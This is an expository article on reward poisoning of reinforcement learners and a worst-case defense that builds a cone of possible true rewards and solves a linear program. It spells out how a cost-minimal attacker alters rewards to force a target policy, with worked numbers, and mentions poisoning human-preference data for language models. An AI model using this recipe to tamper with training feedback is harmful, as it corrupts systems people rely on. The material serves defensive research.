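# Worst-case defense of a reinforcement learner whose rewards may have been poisoned toward a target policy

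## How an attacker steers a learner by changing its rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the "learner" or "agent", learns how to act from numerical rewards. The learner takes an action, receives a reward, lands in a new situation and acts again, trying to collect as much reward as it can over time. In a reward poisoning attack, someone alters the rewards during training so that a way of acting the attacker has picked looks better than every alternative. The learner's algorithm still works normally, so it adopts the behavior the attacker picked.

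Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a defense that leaves the altered rewards unchanged and plans for the worst true rewards that could have produced them. In 2023, they published a reworked version under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with partly different theorems. In both versions, the defense works backward from the rewards the learner sees to the rewards the attacker may have started from, so it needs an exact model of the attacker, which comes from earlier work on attacks.

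*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems derive their rewards from human feedback or records of user behavior, and people can manipulate either. It also mentions training on an untrusted simulator, where someone can tamper with the reward channel. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who edits the rewards in a recorded data set before the learner trains on it. These are all training-time attacks, which change what the learner learns. A test-time attack leaves the learned behavior unchanged and alters the learner's inputs, for instance by changing pixels on the screen of an agent that already knows how to play Pong.

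### Policies and their scores

The usual model of a learner's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states and a set of actions, both finite here. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone (hence "Markov"), and a starting distribution gives the probability of each first state. The reward function R assigns a number to every state-action pair. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

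Ma and colleagues use a process of this kind with two states. In each state, the learner can stay or move to the other. The reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. To compare policies, add up the rewards that a policy earns, discounting each one for its delay, and take the expected total. The score, ρ, is that total times 1 − γ:

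ρ(π) = E[ (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t) ], summed over the steps t = 1, 2, 3, …

The factor 1 − γ puts the score on the same scale as a single reward. In the two-state process, always staying earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so its score is 1.

The occupancy measure, ψ, is the same kind of sum with visits in place of rewards. For each state-action pair, ψ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, and the shares add up to 1. If the policy that always moves starts in the first state, it is there at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so moving out of the first state has a share of 0.1 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …), about 0.53. Moving out of the second state has the other 0.47, and staying has a share of zero in both states.

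A score is occupancy times reward:

ρ(π) = Σ ψ(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs.

To see why, we can group the terms of the score by state-action pair instead of by time. Every visit to a pair earns the same reward, so the pair contributes that reward times the total weight of its visits, which is the pair's entry in ψ. Summing over all pairs gives the score as the dot product ⟨ψ, R⟩.

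A policy's score is a weighted average of rewards. The weights are the policy's occupancy measure, which depends only on the policy and the transition rule, so an attacker who changes only the rewards leaves the weights unchanged. Each policy's score therefore responds linearly to the changes in reward, which makes both the attack and the defense tractable.

### The smallest change that works

Let R be the true reward, which measures how well the learner really does and which the learner never sees. Let R̂ be the poisoned reward, which the learner receives. The attacker has a deterministic target policy π† and wants it to lead every other deterministic policy by a margin ε† greater than zero. The attack problem is:

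choose R̂ to minimize ‖R̂ − R‖₂

subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε† for every deterministic policy π other than π†.

Here ρ̂ is the score under the poisoned reward, and ‖R̂ − R‖₂ is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. The attacker looks for the reward function nearest to the true one under which the target policy wins by the margin. A solution is called a cost-minimal attack, and with Euclidean distance there is exactly one.

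The attacker keeps the change small to avoid detection. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attacker, who knows the whole decision process, including the true rewards and transitions. This is a strong assumption, but a standard one in this literature. The attacker need not know the learner's algorithm, as long as the algorithm looks for the best policy under the rewards it receives.

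The margin is partly a guard against ties, since a learner that finds two policies equally good may not pick the attacker's target. It is also needed for a smallest attack to exist, as Ma and colleagues explain, because if any positive lead were enough, the attacker could always make the change slightly smaller.

Ma and colleagues were the first to pose the minimal-change attack on a reinforcement learner, in a slightly different form that applies the margin to Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action once and following the policy afterward. In every state, the target action's Q-value must exceed every other action's by the margin. For the two-state process, with "always move" as the target and a margin of 1, the smallest attack swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1. This changes four rewards by 1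 each, for a Euclidean distance of 2.

In larger problems, the change can be small relative to the original rewards. Ma and colleagues made an agent in a grid world follow the attacker's chosen route by adding a change of length 2.64 to a reward vector of length 21.61. For a simulated vehicle, the figures were 0.73 and 112.94.

Altering rewards does not always alter behavior, so a successful attack has to change how the actions compare. When Ma and colleagues applied reward shaping, an established technique for speeding up learning, to the two-state process, all four rewards fell by 1 and staying remained the best choice.

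Rakhsha and colleagues then defined the margin on scores instead of Q-values, for learners that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), added discounted rewards and let the attacker change rewards and transitions together. The first paper had allowed changes to only one or the other. Banihashem and colleagues use discounted rewards and let the attacker change only rewards.

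### Why checking the neighbors is enough

As it stands, the attack problem has one constraint for every deterministic policy except the target. The number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. A grid world in the 2023 version's simulations has 4 actions and 18 states, which gives nearly 69 billion policies.

Almost all of these constraints are redundant. A neighbor policy differs from the target policy in the action for a single state, and the grid world has 18 × 3 = 54 of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that if the target policy leads every neighbor by the margin, it leads every deterministic policy by the margin. A policy that departs from the target in two states therefore can't come within the margin if each departure on its own loses by at least that much.

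In the proof, the target's lead over a neighbor that takes action a in state s equals the share of time the neighbor spends in s, times the amount by which the target action's Q-value exceeds that of a. If the lead is positive, the target's action has the higher Q-value. When the target leads every neighbor, its action in each state is therefore strictly the best one to take before continuing with the target policy, so the target is the only optimal policy.

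A policy that differs from the target in several states also trails it by at least the margin. Because the policy scores less than the target, in at least one of those states the target's action must have a higher Q-value under the policy than the policy's own action. Switching to the target's action in that state does not lower the score and leaves one fewer difference. Repeating this until one difference remains produces a neighbor of the target, which trails the target by at least the margin. The original policy scores no higher than this neighbor, so it trails by at least as much.

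The attacker has only a few constraints to satisfy, all linear in the rewards because a score is occupancy times reward. Minimizing a distance under linear constraints is a convex problem, which standard software solves.

All this requires that every policy reach every state, a property known as ergodicity. In the two-state process, if the target is "always stay" and the learner starts in the first state, it never enters the second. A neighbor policy that would move out of the second state therefore earns exactly what the target earns, whatever the rewards are. No reward function can make the target earn more than this neighbor, so the attack problem has no solution. In the 2023 version, Banihashem and colleagues give this as the main reason for the assumption. To satisfy it in their grid world, they made each action fail 10% of the time and send the agent to a random state.

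Rarely visited states are also a problem for the attacker. By the formula for the lead, a state where the neighbor spends 1% of its time needs a difference in Q-values of 100 times the margin. Ma and colleagues' attacker avoids this problem because a margin on Q-values is the same in every state, however rarely the learner visits it.

Given ergodicity, an attack on the rewards exists for any target policy. Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own margin, ε, by setting the reward to (1 − γ)ε for the target policy's action in each state and −γε for every other action. Each target action then has a Q-value of exactly ε, and every other action has a Q-value of zero.

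The recipe depends on the attacker being able to set each reward to any value. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study a setting where rewards are bounded and depend linearly on features of each state-action pair, and where the attacker changes feedback over many episodes of learning. They give a convex problem that tests whether the attacker can force a given target with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, or whether the tampering must grow in proportion to it. An attacker who can tamper only a limited amount therefore cannot force some targets, even on a learner with no defense. Banihashem and colleagues limit neither the rewards nor the total tampering.

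The neighbor check also works when the learner starts without a reward function. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) apply it to methods for fine-tuning large language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Their attacker adds fabricated comparisons to the data. In the simplest case, the learner fits a reward function to the comparisons and then maximizes it. The attack succeeds once the target policy scores higher than each of its neighbors under the fitted rewards.

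### One state, three actions

The calculation is short enough to do by hand when there is one state and three actions, A, B and C. The state never changes, so a deterministic policy is a choice of one action, and its score is that action's reward. If the target is "always B", its neighbors "always A" and "always C" are the only other deterministic policies it must beat.

Let the true rewards be A = 10, B = 3 and C = 9. The attacker wants B, with a margin of 1, and measures the change by Euclidean distance. Write a, b and c for the poisoned rewards. The attacker has to minimize

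(a − 10)² + (b − 3)² + (c − 9)²

subject to b ≥ a + 1 and b ≥ c + 1.

Suppose first that the attacker considers only A, the best action. The smallest change that puts B ahead of A by 1 lowers A's reward to a = 6 and raises B's to b = 7. But C's reward is still 9, higher than both, so the attacker has to account for C too.

Fix b for the moment at some value below 10. Both A and C then pay too much, and the attacker has to lower each of them to b − 1. Going any lower would add cost and gain nothing. So a = c = b − 1, and the quantity to minimize becomes

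(b − 11)² + (b − 3)² + (b − 10)².

This is the sum of squared distances from b to the numbers 11, 3 and 10, and it is smallest at their average, 24/3 = 8. Since 8 is below 10, the supposition holds, and because the problem is convex, no other answer is better. The attacker therefore sets b = 8 and a = c = 7.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | −3 |
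| B (target) | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| C | 9 | 7 | −2 |

The squared changes add up to 38, so the distance is about 6.2. In effect, the attacker has moved 3 units of reward from A to B and 2 from C to B, and the total is still 22. Cruder attacks require larger changes. Raising B alone to 11 gives a distance of 8, and leaving B at 3 while lowering A and C to 2 gives about 10.6. In their first paper, Rakhsha and colleagues use an attack of this last kind, which leaves the target's own rewards unchanged, to get an upper bound on the distance for the best attack. Their lower bound is 4 here.

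The numbers match an illustration in the 2023 version by Banihashem and colleagues. The illustration has seven actions, but the attack changes the rewards of only three because the other four are already far enough below the target.

A learner that trusts the rewards it sees, 7, 8 and 7, plays B. It expects 8 and earns 3, when A would have earned it 10. The loss could be far larger. If B's true reward had been −1,000, the attacker could still have made the learner play B, though it would have had to change the rewards much more.

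The defender can find and remove the altered rewards, or use a learning algorithm that still does well when a limited part of its data is corrupt. The defender can also keep the rewards of 7, 8 and 7, work out which true rewards the attacker could have started from, and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

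## Which true rewards could lie behind the poisoned ones

A learner that sees rewards of 7, 8 and 7 cannot tell from the numbers alone what they were before an attack. It also needs an assumption about how the attacker chose the change, and without one no defense can guarantee anything. In the 2023 version, Banihashem and colleagues prove this with an attacker that has no preference between small and large changes. Whatever the true rewards are, 7, 8 and 7 suits this attacker as well as any other rewards that put B ahead by the margin, so every reward function could be the true one. Rewards have no lower limit in this setting, so whichever policy the learner picks, some possible true reward function makes its score as low as we like.

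This happens whenever the defender considers a constant cost possible, even if they don't believe the cost is constant, because the worst case covers every cost function they consider possible. Knowing that all rewards lie between, say, 0 and 10 would not help much. The worst case would then be 0 for every policy, which is a guarantee but gives the defender no reason to prefer one policy to another.

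Other work on defenses usually assumes a limit on the attack, such as a cap on the total change it makes or on the number of training episodes it affects. Banihashem and colleagues instead assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make the learner adopt the target policy, because such an attack leaves a pattern in the rewards.

### Running the attack backward

Suppose the attacker uses Euclidean distance. For each neighbor policy n, let

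d_n = ψ_n − ψ†

be the neighbor's occupancy measure minus the target's. The dot product of d_n with a reward function is the neighbor's score minus the target's, so the attacker's constraints are

⟨d_n, R̂⟩ ≤ −ε† for every neighbor n.

Each constraint is a flat wall through the space of reward functions, with the permitted functions on one side. If the true reward R violates any constraint, it lies outside the permitted region, and R̂ is the nearest point inside. R̂ behaves as if an elastic string were pulling it toward R while the walls push back, and it rests where these forces cancel.

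The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test of whether a point solves a constrained problem, express this picture in algebra. Each wall has a multiplier λ_n that measures how hard it pushes. The pushes must balance the pull, so R − R̂ = Σ λ_n d_n. R̂ must also be on the permitted side of every wall. No multiplier can be negative, because a wall can push but not pull. A wall that R̂ does not touch has a multiplier of zero, so a neighbor that trails the target by more than the margin has no effect on the solution.

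Because the attack problem is convex and its constraints are linear, these conditions hold at the solution and nowhere else. The defender can therefore use them in the opposite direction, by fixing R̂ and looking for every R that satisfies them. R̂ is on the permitted side already, since the attacker put it there. The walls it touches belong to the neighbors that trail by exactly the margin, and the state-action pairs that define those neighbors make up the tie set, Θ. What remains is

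The true rewards that could lie behind the poisoned rewards R̂ are those of the form R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ_(s,a) − ψ†), where the sum is over the pairs (s, a) in Θ and every α(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here ψ_(s,a) is the occupancy measure of the neighbor that takes action a in state s, and the α's are the multipliers, renamed. The reward functions of this form make up the consistent set, which contains exactly those that would have led the attacker to R̂. Banihashem and colleagues gave this result in the 2021 preprint and kept it unchanged for Euclidean distance in the 2023 version.

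In the three-action example, B leads both A and C by exactly 1, so both are in the tie set. "Always A" has the occupancy measure (1, 0, 0) and the target has (0, 1, 0), which gives a difference of (1, −1, 0). For C the difference is (0, −1, 1). The possible true rewards for A, B and C are therefore

(7 + α_A, 8 − α_A − α_C, 7 + α_C).

Multipliers of 3 and 2 give 10, 3 and 9, which are the actual true rewards, but the defender cannot find those multipliers. Multipliers of 0 and 0 give 7, 8 and 7, in which case B was already ahead and the attacker changed nothing. Multipliers of 1,000 and 0 give 1,007, −992 and 7, and an attacker starting from those rewards would also have produced 7, 8 and 7.

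The consistent set is thus a cone with its tip at the poisoned reward, R̂. It always includes the tip, because the multipliers can all be zero. It is unbounded, because the multipliers have no upper limit. If a reward function is in the set, so is the one twice as far from R̂ in the same direction. Both have R̂ as their nearest permitted point, so the defender cannot tell from R̂ how far the attacker moved the rewards. The cone shrinks to its tip only when the tie set is empty, and then the defender knows that the rewards are genuine.

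### What the cone rules out

The set of possible true rewards can be informative even when it is unbounded. In the example, the true rewards of A and C are each at least 7, and that of B is at most 8. In general, an action other than the target's appears in the occupancy measure of only one neighbor, the one that takes it. Its true reward is therefore never below its poisoned reward, and the two are equal if the action is not in the tie set. In the seven-action illustration from the 2023 version, only two actions are exactly one margin behind the target, so the defender can conclude that the rewards of the other four non-target actions are intact.

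A Euclidean attack also leaves the total reward across all state-action pairs unchanged. Every occupancy measure adds up to 1, so the difference between two of them adds up to 0, and the attack only moves reward from some pairs to others. This is why the total in the example stayed at 22.

The pattern is harder to spot with several states. Both versions of the paper open with a chain of four states in which the learner can go left or right. Each move works 90% of the time and otherwise sends the learner to one of the other states at random. The true reward depends only on the state and is −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 from left to right. The best policy alternates between the two middle states. The attacker wants the learner to always go right, which keeps it in the last state most of the time.

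| State and action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Second state, right | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Third state, left | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Third state, right | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Fourth state, right | −0.5 | 0.19 |

The other four rewards stay as they were. The first row shows a lower reward for going right in the second state, even though the attacker wants the learner to go right there. This is because the neighbor that turns back in the third state spends far more time in the second state than the target does, so a lower reward there reduces the neighbor's return more than the target's. This one neighbor accounts for all four changes. Each is about −1.2 times the difference between its occupancy measure and the target's, and they add up to zero. A defender who looked only for inflated rewards on the target's actions would miss part of the attack.

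### A bounded margin and a bounded budget

If the defender doesn't know the attacker's margin, Banihashem and colleagues let it assume an upper bound, ε_D. This bound limits only the margin, not the size of the attack, which can be large even when the margin is small. With a margin of 1, an attacker who starts from true rewards of 1,007, −992 and 7 has to change two of them by 1,000 each.

Uncertainty about the margin also doesn't enlarge the set in the example. If an attack changed anything, at least one multiplier is positive, so at least one neighbor trails by exactly the margin and none trails by less. The observed gap therefore equals the margin. A defender who assumes only that the margin is at most 2 and sees a gap of 1 can conclude that the attacker either used a margin of 1 or changed nothing. In both cases the true reward is in the cone the defender already had.

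The other way to bound an attack is to limit the change itself. The budget set contains every reward function within some distance B of the poisoned one, so it is a ball around R̂ where the consistent set is a cone. Its worst case has a simple formula. Write the true reward as R̂ + Δ, where the size of Δ is at most B. A policy's true score is then its poisoned score plus ⟨ψ, Δ⟩, and the worst Δ makes that second term as negative as possible. The largest drop that a change of size 1 can cause is, by definition, the dual norm of the occupancy measure, written ‖ψ‖*. A change of size B can cause B times as much, so

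worst-case score of π = ρ̂(π) − B · ‖ψ‖*.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove this for a family of distance measures and derive the worst reward function for each. The resulting recommendation depends heavily on the measure.

Suppose the budget limits how far each single reward can differ from what the learner sees. The worst change lowers every reward by the full budget. Since the occupancy measure adds up to 1, every policy loses exactly that amount and the ranking stays the same, so the target policy, which was best under the poisoned reward, is still best in the worst case. In the example, the largest single change was 5. A defender who knew this could guarantee itself 8 − 5 = 3 by playing B, and only 2 by playing A or C. The guarantee is correct, since B's true reward is 3, but it is useless as a defense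 because the learner still does exactly what the attacker wanted.

With a Euclidean budget, the worst change points opposite to the occupancy measure ψ, so it lowers rewards most at the state-action pairs that the policy visits most. The dual norm is then the Euclidean length of ψ. That length is 1 for a policy that spends all its time on one pair, and it shrinks as the policy spreads its time over more pairs, which reduces the worst-case loss.

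In the example, give the defender the distance of the actual attack, √38, as its budget. A and C look alike, so they should get the same probability: let B have 1/3 + t and the other two 1/3 − t/2 each. The poisoned score is then 7⅓ + t, the squared length of ψ is 1/3 + 3t²/2, and the defender has to maximize

7⅓ + t − √38 · √(1/3 + 3t²/2).

The maximum is at t ≈ 0.063.

| Policy (probabilities of A, B, C) | Poisoned score | Length of ψ | Worst-case score |
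|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (0, 1, 0) | 8.00 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 7.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Equal thirds | 7.33 | 0.58 | 3.77 |
| Best worst case (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 7.40 | 0.58 | 3.81 |

The best policy guarantees about 3.8, roughly twice what the target policy guarantees. Which policy is best depends on the budget. With a budget of 1 or less, playing B all the time is still best. As the budget grows, the best policy approaches playing each of the three actions a third of the time, whatever rewards the learner sees.

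The ball and the cone both contain the actual true rewards, but they overlap only in part. True rewards of 1, 8 and 7 are in the ball, because the attacker would have changed only A's reward, by 6. A cost-minimal attacker would never have made that change, because B was already ahead by 1, so the cone excludes these rewards. The cone does include 1,007, −992 and 7, which are far outside the ball. The ball has the advantage of covering any attacker who stays within the budget, including one who wastes effort. But the defender has to know the budget, which can't be worked out from the poisoned rewards.

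### The same penalty under another name

Subtracting B · ‖ψ‖* from a policy's score is a form of regularization, which means adding a term to the learner's objective that favors some policies over others. In reinforcement learning, this term usually favors more random policies because they explore more and make training more stable. Several papers have shown that the term also protects against changes in the rewards.

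Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that planning against the worst reward function in a set is the same problem as planning with a penalty. They limit the changes to each state's rewards separately. If the limit is on the Euclidean size of the changes, the penalty in a state is that limit times the length of the policy's vector of action probabilities there. The planner no longer has to search for the worst case at every step, which saves a lot of computation. In a 5 × 5 grid world with uncertain rewards and transitions, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the search.

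The equivalence is looser for the most commonly used penalties. Entropy regularization rewards randomness directly, and Derman and colleagues find a corresponding set of reward changes, but that set depends on the policy. It therefore describes an attacker poorly, because the changes an attacker can make should not depend on what the learner does. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which reward changes a learner is protected against when the penalty keeps it close to a reference policy.

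Experiments also give some support. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, trained a simulated running robot on an adversarially altered reward, then measured its performance on the true reward. The robot did better with some entropy regularization than with none, but too much made it do worse.

Giving each state its own budget lets the planner treat the states one by one. It also allows for an attacker who can use the full budget in every state at once. Gadot and colleagues use a single budget for all states, as in the three-action calculation, so a policy gains by spreading its time across states as well as actions. In one test, they drew 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors and averaged the worst 5% of results. The single budget did better than separate ones and was less sensitive to a badly chosen radius.

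They also compare this kind of planning with reward poisoning. The planner knows how far the rewards may have moved and tries to do well anyway, while the attacker tries to move them as little as possible. Banihashem and colleagues' defender, like the planner, tries to do well despite the changed rewards. It knows that the attacker moved them no farther than necessary, but it does not know how far they moved.

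### Where the set comes from

Planning for the worst reward function in a set is older than research on reward poisoning. In that earlier work, the planner is given the set. The general framework is the robust Markov decision process, in which rewards, transitions or both are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a long introduction to the framework, has a section on the case where only the rewards are uncertain.

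In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), the set is a finite list. A robot has to cross a building to a goal while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden sensors. Each sensor placement gives one cost vector, which records how exposed each position is. The robot knows every vector on the list but has to commit to a policy without knowing which one the opponent picked. This makes the problem a two-player zero-sum game. McMahan and colleagues solve it with a linear program over the robot's visit frequencies, which are occupancy measures without the scaling.

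Their robot chooses its path at random. With one known reward function, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so randomizing is never necessary. With a set of possible reward functions, it may be necessary, because an opponent can cover any single path but not all of them. The 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 in the table have the same explanation.

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, start from a best guess at the rewards and a range of possible error for each state. They worry that planning for the worst case gives mediocre results in every case, and that the result depends on a set of possible rewards that people often choose ad hoc. Their method computes every efficient compromise between performing well under the best guess and performing well in the worst case. In a machine-maintenance problem, switching from the best-guess plan to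 the worst-case plan raised the expected cost from about 16.8 to 18.8 and lowered the worst-case cost from about 29.3 to 25.7.

The defender does not choose a radius or error range for the consistent set, so the complaint about ad hoc sets does not apply in the same way. The arbitrary choice is instead how to model the attacker. If the attacker does not minimize cost, or measures it differently than the model assumes, the true reward may lie outside the cone.

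Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, build their set of possible reward functions by asking a user about preferences. Each answer rules out some reward functions, and the rest form a bounded region with flat sides. They then minimize the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score possible under the same reward function. They prefer this to maximizing the worst-case score, which focuses on reward functions under which every policy does badly. Finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time.

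Regret may be the more sensible goal when the set is bounded, but it can't be used to compare policies on the cone in the three-action example, because every policy's worst-case regret is infinite. If the learner always plays A, C's true reward could be 1,007 or a million, so the regret has no upper limit. The same is true of every other policy, including random ones, because no policy can put all its probability on A and also all of it on C. The worst-case score still differs between policies, since it is at least 7 for a learner that always plays A and has no lower limit for one that always plays B.

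## Computing the policy with the best worst case

The defender is looking for the policy whose lowest score over the consistent set is as high as possible:

maximize over π the minimum of ρ(π) over every R in the consistent set.

For each policy, the minimum over the unbounded cone has only two possible values, so it makes sense to solve for it first and then compare the infinitely many stochastic policies.

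### The worst case for a single policy

Fix a policy π with occupancy measure ψ. Every reward function in the cone is R̂ plus a sum of directions ψ_(s,a) − ψ†, each with a multiplier α(s, a) of at least zero. The policy's score is the dot product of ψ with that reward function:

ρ(π) = ρ̂(π) + Σ α(s, a) · Γ(s, a), summed over the pairs (s, a) in the tie set,

where Γ(s, a) = ⟨ψ_(s,a) − ψ†, ψ⟩.

The defender can compute the poisoned score ρ̂(π) and every Γ, which we call the policy's alignment with the corresponding direction, so only the α's are unknown.

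Suppose first that no alignment is negative. The α's aren't negative either, so the sum is at least zero and the true score is at least the poisoned score. The two scores are equal when every α is zero, which the cone allows, so the worst-case score is ρ̂(π).

If one alignment is negative, say −0.1, setting its α to 1,000 and the others to zero gives a reward function in the cone under which the policy scores 100 below the poisoned score. With an α of one million, it scores 100,000 below, so the worst-case score has no lower limit.

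Banihashem and colleagues prove this as Lemma F.1 of the 2023 version, and the 2021 preprint contains the same result.

In the three-action example, the two directions are (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), so a policy's alignments are the probability of A minus the probability of B, and the probability of C minus the probability of B.

| Policy (probabilities of A, B, C) | Alignment for A | Alignment for C | Worst-case score |
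|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | No lower limit |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | −0.1 | −0.1 | No lower limit |
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | 7⅓ |

The third policy was the best for a defender who knew the size of the attack. It fails on the cone because it plays B a little too often. It would score about −90 if the true rewards were 1,007, −992 and 7.

The overlap between two policies is the dot product of their occupancy measures, which is large when both spend their time on the same state-action pairs. The alignment Γ(s, a) is at least zero when π overlaps with the neighbor at least as much as with the target. The attacker took reward away from the pairs that the neighbor visits more and added it to those that the target visits more, so a policy that overlaps enough with the neighbor did at least as well before the attack as it appears to do now.

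### From a max-min problem to a linear program

A policy with a negative alignment can't be the answer if some other policy has no negative alignments. In the 2021 preprint, Banihashem and colleagues prove that a policy with no negative alignments always exists. Any policy that never chooses the target's action has no overlap with the target, and its overlap with a neighbor can't be negative, so all its alignments are at least zero.

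The max-min problem therefore no longer involves the true reward and reduces to choosing the policy with the highest poisoned score among those with no negative alignment.

The defender still has to search the stochastic policies. A score is not linear in a policy's action probabilities, because a change in one state also changes how often the learner reaches the others. It is linear in the occupancy measure, so the search runs over occupancy measures instead. This gives the linear program in Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 version:

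maximize Σ ψ(s, a) · R̂(s, a)

subject to

1. Σ_a ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · σ(s) + γ · Σ ψ(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s) for every state s, where the second sum is over all pairs (s′, a′);
2. ψ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state-action pair;
3. ⟨ψ_(s,a) − ψ†, ψ⟩ ≥ 0 for every pair (s, a) in the tie set.

Here σ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The occupancy measures of the target and its neighbors are constants, which the defender computes beforehand.

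The equations in the first line are the Bellman flow constraints. They require the share of time the learner spends in a state to equal the share from starting there plus the share from arriving from somewhere else. Under the policy that always moves in the two-state process, the learner spends about 0.526 of its time in the first state and 0.474 in the second. The flow constraint for the first state holds, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.474 is about 0.526.

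To turn the solution into a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π_D(a | s) = ψ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ψ(s, a′).

Ergodicity ensures that the total is never zero.

This works only if every vector that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of a real policy. Otherwise the program could return a solution that no learner can carry out. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proves directly that this condition holds. Any vector that satisfies the constraints gives a policy when divided as above. That policy's occupancy measure must satisfy a stricter set of equations, in which the time spent in each state splits among the actions in the policy's proportions. The original vector also satisfies these equations, because the policy's proportions came from it. Since γ is less than 1, the equations have only one solution, so the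 vector and the occupancy measure are the same.

Syed and colleagues needed this result for a different max-min problem. Their learner watches an expert and tries to do at least as well, knowing only that the reward function is a weighted average of several known functions. Because the weights add up to 1, the worst case is always one of those functions. Their program has an extra variable for the guaranteed lead over the expert, and one constraint per known function that limits it. The defender's program doesn't need this variable because the α's have no upper limit. The worst case is therefore either at the tip of the cone or infinitely far from it, and the alignment constraints exclude every policy for which it is infinitely far.

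### The procedure

The defender starts with the poisoned reward, the transition rule, the starting distribution, the discount factor and a value for the margin. The steps are:

1. Find the best policy under the poisoned reward. This is the target policy, because the attacker made it the only optimal one.
2. Compute the occupancy measure and the poisoned score of the target and of each neighbor.
3. Subtract each neighbor's score from the target's. The smallest difference is the observed gap, and the neighbors that trail by exactly the margin give the tie set. A defender who has only an upper bound on the margin uses the bound or the observed gap, whichever is smaller.
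4. Solve the linear program.
5. Divide each entry of the solution by the total for its state to get the defense policy.

If the tie set is empty, there are no alignment constraints and the program returns the target policy.

The third step needs some care on a computer, because numerical error usually makes numbers that should be equal differ slightly. Banihashem and colleagues used CVXPY, an optimization package for Python, with a precision of 10⁻⁵. They counted a neighbor as tied if the target's lead over it differed from the margin by at most 10⁻⁴.

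For the grid world with 18 states and 4 actions, the program has 72 variables, 18 flow constraints and at most 54 alignment constraints.

### When actions do not affect where the learner goes

The program has a solution that needs no computer when actions change only the learner's rewards and not its next state. Every policy then spends the same share of time, μ(s), in each state s. A neighbor's occupancy measure differs from the target's in just two entries, because it moves μ(s) from the target's action to the neighbor's. The alignment constraint for (s, a) becomes

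π(a | s) ≥ π(π†(s) | s).

The learner must take a tied action at least as often as it takes the target's action in the same state. No constraint links one state to another, so the defender can treat each state separately.

The target's action has the highest poisoned reward in its state, the tied actions have the second highest, and all other actions have lower rewards. Moving probability from these other actions evenly onto the target's action and the tied ones raises the poisoned score without breaking any constraint, so the policy should give the other actions no probability. The target's action should then get as much probability as the constraints allow, which happens when every tied action has the same probability as the target's.

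In a state with k tied actions, the defense policy therefore chooses each of them and the target's action with equal probability, 1/(k + 1). In a state without ties, it always takes the target's action.

The margin is a difference in scores, so the reward gap that counts as a tie depends on how often the learner visits the state. A tied action's poisoned reward is lower than the target action's by the margin divided by μ(s). If the margin is 1 and the learner spends a tenth of its time in the state, the gap is 10.

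In the three-action example, both A and C are tied, so each action gets a third. The poisoned score is (7 + 8 + 7)/3 = 22/3, or 7⅓. For any true rewards in the cone, the score is

[(7 + α_A) + (8 − α_A − α_C) + (7 + α_C)] / 3 = 22/3.

The α's cancel, so the learner gets 22/3 whatever the attacker did. The true rewards of 10, 3 and 9 also average 22/3. Banihashem and colleagues prove that these two values are equal whenever actions do not affect transitions.

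### When actions do affect where the learner goes

In the four-state chain, the target policy always goes right, and one neighbor, which turns back in the third state, trails it by exactly the margin of 0.1. By analogy with the uniform rule, the learner might go right or turn back with equal probability in the third state and always go right in the others. The flow constraints give the following results for this policy and three others that differ only in how often they turn back in the third state.

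| Chance of turning back in the third state | Share of time in the last state | Alignment | Poisoned score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (target) | 0.79 | −0.43 | 0.11 | No lower limit |
| 50% | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.09 | No lower limit |
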